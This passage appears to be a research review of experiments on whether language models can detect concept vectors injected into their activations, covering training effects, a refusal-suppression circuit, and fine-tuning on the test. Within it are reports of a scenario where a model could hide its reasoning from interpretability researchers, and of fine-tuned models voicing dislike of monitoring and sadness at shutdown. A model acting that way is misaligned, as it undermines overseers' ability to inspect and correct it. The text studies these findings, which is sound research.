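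Each view is probably partly right. In Qwen 32B, the document increased the influence of an existing trace of the injection on the answer, while in Llama it mostly taught the model to claim detection. The Kulveit team's change of wording fits this mixed picture. In its earlier abstract, the team credited "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms", and in the revised one it describes a document "arguing that AI introspection is possible".

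A reversed document could help separate the two. It would describe systems like the model as feeling unusually clear after an injection and answering "no", and as answering "yes" when nothing has happened. If the model followed this pattern, the document would be determining which answer the disturbance produced. If the model still said "yes" mainly after injections, the link between injections and "yes" answers would be harder to attribute to the document.

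### From the prompt to the training text

Training text changes a model's weights, so its effects may differ from those of a document in the prompt, which affects only one conversation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) concludes that even the ordinary amount of discussion about AI in pretraining text affects how models behave. In one of its test scenarios, a model can share knowledge about itself with interpretability researchers or use that knowledge to hide parts of its reasoning.

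The effect can also go beyond what the text contains. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on claims of being conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, neither of which appeared in the training text. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. Similarly, a model trained on reports of injected thoughts might learn to speak as a system that has such thoughts, even in tests that nobody has described.

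Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models, because the developers don't disclose their training text. If a new model does better than Opus 4.1, outsiders can't tell whether it has better access to its states, has read the published transcripts or has practised on injections during training. If it could recite Lindsey's 50 concepts when asked, that would show it had seen the list, but a model that couldn't might have read the list without memorising it. For models with public training text, such as OLMo, researchers can search the text for the prompt. They could also train copies with and without the relevant documents, which would be the most direct test.

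### What testers need to renew

The hidden draw has to be new on every trial and come from an unpublished seed. That is enough to keep a model that guesses at chance accuracy, even if everything else about the test is public.

A new list of concepts also helps if a model has trained on injections of the 50 published ones, because it might respond to those vectors in particular. Researchers may also have tuned their settings to the published concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* chose its settings on 50 concepts and then tested 100 others. Gemma 3 27B detected and correctly named 38% of the first 50 and 33% of the other 100, with 3 false alarms in 972 control trials. Its success therefore didn't depend much on the concepts used for tuning. Testers should also replace the unrelated control questions, for the same reason.

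The kind of intervention matters most for a model that has learned to talk about injected thoughts, because a new kind requires a different answer. The location task that Zou and colleagues used had no free-form reply and no grader, so a convincing style could not help a model. Ferrara altered individual attention heads and other internal features as well as the residual stream, and found no detection with any of them.

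Changing the intervention can also show that an earlier success was weaker than it looked. vgel had a badly behaved, fine-tuned copy of Qwen process the first part of the conversation, then switched to the original model. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" on the detection question rose from 0.8% to 6.0%. This looked like detection because the probability hardly changed on questions with obvious answers. In the later study, Kulveit's team added questions without a clear answer. Averaged over all the prompts, the swap changed the probability of "yes" by 11.9 points on those questions and by only 0.8 points on the detection question, so the team no longer counts the result as detection.

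*All Quiet on the Neural Front* replaced the concept with a pain state and tried three wordings, one of them modelled on the published protocol. Qwen2.5-32B named the pain in none of 2,880 trials. Among the smaller models, the injected state helped only Llama 3.1 8B to report a change, and only with the protocol-like wording at the highest strength. In 8 of 120 trials, it reported a change with the injection but not in a copy of the conversation without it. The test materials are now public, so a future model could have read about this test too before taking it.

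## How training shapes the readiness to report

A model that denies having an injected thought may have no internal signal of the injection, or it may have one but answer "no" by default. Training can change the signal, the readiness to report it, or both, and the hit rate alone doesn't show which.

Suppose that on each trial some value inside the model reflects how disturbed its processing is. The value varies around 0 on control trials and around 2 on injection trials, in both cases along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "yes" whenever the value is above a threshold t. Then

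hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − 2)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a threshold of 1, the model detects 84% of injections and raises a false alarm on 16% of control trials. With a threshold of 3, it detects 16% and raises a false alarm on about 0.1%. The signal is the same, with a d′ of 2 either way. A tester who ran 100 control trials on the stricter model would probably see no false alarms and conclude that it had a weak ability, although it has as much information as a model that detects five times as many injections.

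A model that habitually denies having inner states behaves as if it had a high threshold for reporting them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines where in training this habit comes from, what it looks like inside a model, and what happens when researchers weaken it.

### From base model to assistant

Most of the study's experiments injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, usually at layer 37 of 62. The finished assistant detected 38% of the injections on average, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time, including "garlic" every time, and never detected 63 others, including "silk". It raised no false alarms when the prompt numbered the trial from 1 to 10, but some other numbers did cause them. "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

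The base model answered "yes" on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials. A model with a usable signal and a low threshold for saying "yes" should still say it more often after an injection, so willingness to say "yes" isn't enough to detect injections.

To find out when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of good example replies, left the model with many false alarms and no ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability appeared at the next stage, preference optimization, which shows the model two replies to the same prompt and favours the better one. OLMo's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), where the loss for each pair is

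loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))]).

π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the same probability before this stage, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as good replies become more likely relative to bad ones.

The researchers then took the version of OLMo from before this stage and trained copies of it in different ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs:

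| Further training | Hit rate minus false alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting model | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts good and bad replies | +14.3 |
| DPO with the labels "good" and "bad" shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the good replies | −13.5 |

The effect seems to depend on the contrast between good and bad replies and hardly at all on the subject of the pairs. Pairs about mathematics alone produced a difference of +7.8 points, and multilingual pairs alone produced +14.9. The researchers don't know why ordinary preferences about ordinary replies should have this effect. A lower tendency to say "yes" would explain the drop in false alarms, but it can't by itself turn a negative difference into a positive one unless garbled replies, which the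 grader counted as "no", had been hiding a signal in the earlier version.

The effect is also modest. After DPO, OLMo both detected and named the concept on only 7% of trials. In Gemma's base model, the difference after DPO was at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished assistant, so something else in Google's post-training must matter.

Not all reports depend on post-training. Rubin and colleagues tested the OLMo 3 base model, which could usually identify which of nine sentences they had altered. The model had to choose one of nine labels and had no option to answer "no", so a model can answer the question without deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to claim a detection.

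The threshold also varies with the model's role. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles or removed them, Gemma detected fewer injections but still raised no false alarms. When they rewrote the exchange as a story, or as a dialogue between a researcher named Alice and an AI named Bob, the model reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

### A circuit that weakens a default "no"

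Besides attention heads, each layer has a component called an MLP, which processes each token position separately. The researchers went through the layers after the injection one at a time, replacing the MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. Doing this at layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Doing the same to a layer's attention heads made little difference.

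They then split the MLPs' computations into features, each of which is active in a recognisable kind of context. They identified the 200 features that pushed the model's first word most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. The most important gate is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". During the test, it is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

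Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their values from injection trials into runs without an injection made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore account for much of the model's detection, but not all of it. They matter less for naming the injected concept. When the researchers prefilled a claim of detection, resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

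A far larger set of features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, together suppress the gates. Most are in the layers just after the injection, and each becomes more active as the activations move in a particular direction. Some match the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal writing. No small group of carriers is essential. Resetting about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

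The circuit needs two stages because a single feature can't respond equally to movement in opposite directions. In a much simplified version, let s be the size of a disturbance along one axis:

carrier A = max(0, s)

carrier B = max(0, −s)

gate = max(0, 2 − A − B)

Without a disturbance, the gate is at 2 and the model outputs "no". If s is 2 or −2, one of the carriers lowers the gate to 0, and the model can output "yes".

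In Gemma's base model, the main gate responds much less to injections than in the post-trained model, which suggests that post-training built this part of the circuit. The researchers examined the base model using features learned from the post-trained model, so they may have missed some of what the base model does. But replacing whole MLP outputs, which doesn't rely on those features, didn't reveal an important layer in the base model either.

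### Tests against a simple link to "yes"

A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model give affirmative answers. To test this, the researchers divided their concepts into those the model detected on at least 32% of trials and those it detected less often, then calculated the direction between the two groups' average vectors. If this direction fully explained the difference in detection, swapping the vectors' components along it between the groups would make each group behave like the other.

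Exchanging the component had only part of that effect. Giving often-detected concepts the component of rarely detected ones lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Exchanging the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%. For rarely detected concepts, either exchange raised the rate from about 9% to about a third. The rest of the vector therefore matters about as much as the direction.

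The researchers also injected the difference between two concepts, v, and then its reverse, −v. Suppose the model says "yes" whenever an injection lies far enough along some direction d, so that v · d exceeds a positive threshold. Then −v can't also produce a "yes", because (−v) · d is negative. Yet the model detected both v and −v in 23.3% of the pairs made from two often-detected concepts, which this rule can't explain. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted a "yes" also had almost no effect on detection.

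Another prompt offered a reward for detecting a thought and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The model still detected injections at a moderate rate without false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it says "yes" so that it can talk about the concept.

These results don't rule out the loss of confidence that *Introspection or entropy?* found in other open models. The main gate responds to emphatic "no" answers in all kinds of text, so an injection that suppresses it might also weaken the model's "no" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Recording the gates during such questions would show whether the circuit is specific to injected thoughts. The recordings would also bear on the dispute about general alarms, since a general alarm would need a circuit that responds to disturbances in many directions.

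### Learned denial

Post-training teaches many assistants to refuse harmful requests and to deny having thoughts. The researchers suspected that the two habits were connected, and that together they suppressed correct reports. They calculated a refusal direction r, the difference between Gemma's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removed it from the residual stream at each layer:

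h′ = h − w · (h · r / |r|²) · r,

where w sets how much of it to remove.

At injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 53%, which means percentage points, since the rate rose almost sixfold. The share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

A lower threshold could produce these figures without any change in the signal. After the removal, d′ is about 1.8. A model with the same d′ and a threshold strict enough to give a 10.8% hit rate would raise false alarms on only about 0.1% of control trials, too few to show up in most experiments. This calculation is only a rough check because it treats all concepts alike, although the model detects some far better than others.

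Removing the refusal direction also helped four other open models, with peak gains of at least about 15 points. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help.

The researchers also targeted the denial of inner states directly, since it differs from refusing to explain how to build a weapon. They fine-tuned five models on about 1,000 preference pairs in which the better reply affirmed inner states and the worse one denied them. In a second version, the better reply claimed only a functional counterpart to a human state, such as "something in me plays the same role". At strength 2, the first version improved detection in four models and the second in all five. False alarms stayed near zero. Pairs that favoured an emotional style sharply increased false alarms, while pairs that favoured tentative wording had no effect. The content of the replies produced the improvement, much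 as the document about AI introspection helped Qwen. Two assistants with equally good signals could therefore score very differently because their developers taught them to talk about themselves differently.

The study's largest gain came from training on the test itself. The researchers added a single vector to the output of Gemma's layer 29 MLP on every input and adjusted it until the model answered correctly for 400 injected concepts. On 100 other concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate at which the model both detected and correctly named the concept rose by 54.7 points. False alarms stayed at zero. A 74.7-point rise means the model detected at most about a quarter of these injections before training and at least about three-quarters afterwards.

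The researchers believe that the vector mainly amplifies an existing ability, because the model remained most sensitive to injections at about the same layers. But the vector also suppressed the main gate by itself and shifted the decision towards features in the last few layers, so it seems to bypass part of the original circuit.

### Training on injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, changed the models' weights more extensively. They fine-tuned seven open assistants, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injections of 500 concepts at six strengths. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept and taught the model to name it. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a concept other than the injected one. The remaining quarter had either random noise as large as a concept vector or no injection, and the correct answer was "no". They mixed in an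 equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

They then tested the models on 121 concepts that they had left out of the training:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct naming after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
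| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the seven models raised a false alarm in this test, though with 125 control trials, the true rate for any one of them could be as high as about 2.4%. The training was much less effective on DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa can't fully explain why. Gemma's detection rate rose with injection strength, from zero at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

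Misleading text had only a limited effect. Gemma still named the right concept 89% of the time when the prompt included a false claim that the injected thought was about another concept, and 70% of the time when the prompt made that other concept the topic of the conversation.

The detector was much more selective about the kind of vector. The training used vectors made by Lindsey's method. Fonseca Rivera and Africa then made vectors for the same purpose in other ways, scaled them to the same size, and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

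| Method of making the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method's vectors | Detection by Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the average, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

They conclude that the model learned to detect certain directions rather than anything unusual. This is evidence against a general anomaly detector in these trained models, though the training had explicitly taught them to ignore random noise. The failures with principal components are harder to interpret, because such a vector captures how a concept's activations vary from prompt to prompt and may not represent the concept at all. If it doesn't, ignoring it is not an error.

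In Gemma, the changes caused by injecting different concepts start in different directions and gradually turn towards a shared detection direction. Their average cosine similarity to it rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. Before fine-tuning, the model turns injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but towards a direction that doesn't trigger a report. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have redirected an existing process instead of building a new one.

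After training to detect injections, Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before, even when nothing was injected. Removing refusal also improves detection, so detection and refusal seem to conflict in these models.

### Whether a trained pass counts

Training on injections doesn't reveal which concept will be tested, because the experimenter draws it at random after training ends. The training examples teach the model to say "I detect an injected thought about", but the word that comes next has to depend on its altered activations.

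After training, the same test score is much weaker evidence of a broad introspective ability. A pass favours general self-monitoring only to the extent that a general monitor is more likely to pass than a narrow detector is. A detector built for injected concept vectors is unlikely in a model that has never practised on them, but we would expect one in a model that has practised on thousands.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* argues, more optimistically, that training can develop a general ability. Its researchers trained small Llama models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection, varying the layer between examples. Averaged over layers and injection strengths, the 1B model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The researchers also trained a version to name the injected concept, then tested it on a task it had not been trained on, choosing which of two sentences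 had the stronger injection. Its accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, and the researchers infer that it had learned a general way to detect disturbances in its own residual stream.

But chance on that task is 50%, so on average the trained model did about as well as guessing, and most of the improvement came from losing a tendency to choose the weaker injection. The rise in its best result, from 49.9% to 100%, is more impressive but comes from a search over settings. The tasks are also closely related, since naming the sentence that stands out most would work for both. In the 3B and 8B models, average accuracy on the unpracticed task rose by at most about 1 and 4 points, respectively.

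Models that nobody trained to report anything provide better support for the hopeful view. Atkinson and colleagues compare the sudden improvement in their models' self-reports to grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has mastered its training examples. Training the models to make choices eventually led them to describe those choices accurately, which a narrow detector trained for the test can't explain. Rubin and colleagues also cite research by Tang and colleagues, who found that models' accurate self-reports can rely on information that accompanies an internal signal rather than on the signal itself. Training on interventions reduced this reliance, presumably because an intervention can change the signal without changing what usually accompanies it.

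The vector that raised Gemma's detection by 75 points supports the opposite view, that training installs a detector for one task. The researchers tested whether the improved model was also better at recognising words that someone had put into its replies. It recognised 16.1% of them, down from 36.3%, while its false alarm rate fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. A stricter threshold explains some of this drop, but if nothing else had changed, the hit rate should have been about 27%. The model also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to exam questions. The training had rewarded short, confident answers, and the model's replies became about half as long, which may have caused some of these declines. The researchers call the vector a narrow intervention and think broader training might do better.

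Detecting an injection didn't help the models in *Steering Awareness* resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors for wrong answers to factual questions, the trained Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. Some of the gap arises because the original models more often produced garbled text at high strengths. Still, the trained models seem to use the detection signal in their reports without using it to correct their other answers.

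Researchers could test between the two views by leaving whole kinds of internal state out of the training. For example, they could train a model on concept vectors, then test it by altering single attention heads, editing the weights, or injecting vectors that point in very different directions but demonstrably change what the model writes about. They could also ask about states that arise without an intervention, such as which of several sports the model has silently chosen, and check its answer against its activations. A task-specific detector should fail on most of these tests, while a cultivated ability should carry over to at least some of them.

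Such a test would need a second model trained on the same dialogues and injections, but with the correct answers shuffled among the trials. This model would learn the same phrases and perhaps the same willingness to say "yes", but not which internal states go with which answer. If both models improved equally on the new tasks, the improvement would come from the way of talking they learned from the dialogues. Scoring both models by d′ as well as hit rate would help distinguish better access to internal states from a change in the threshold for saying "yes".
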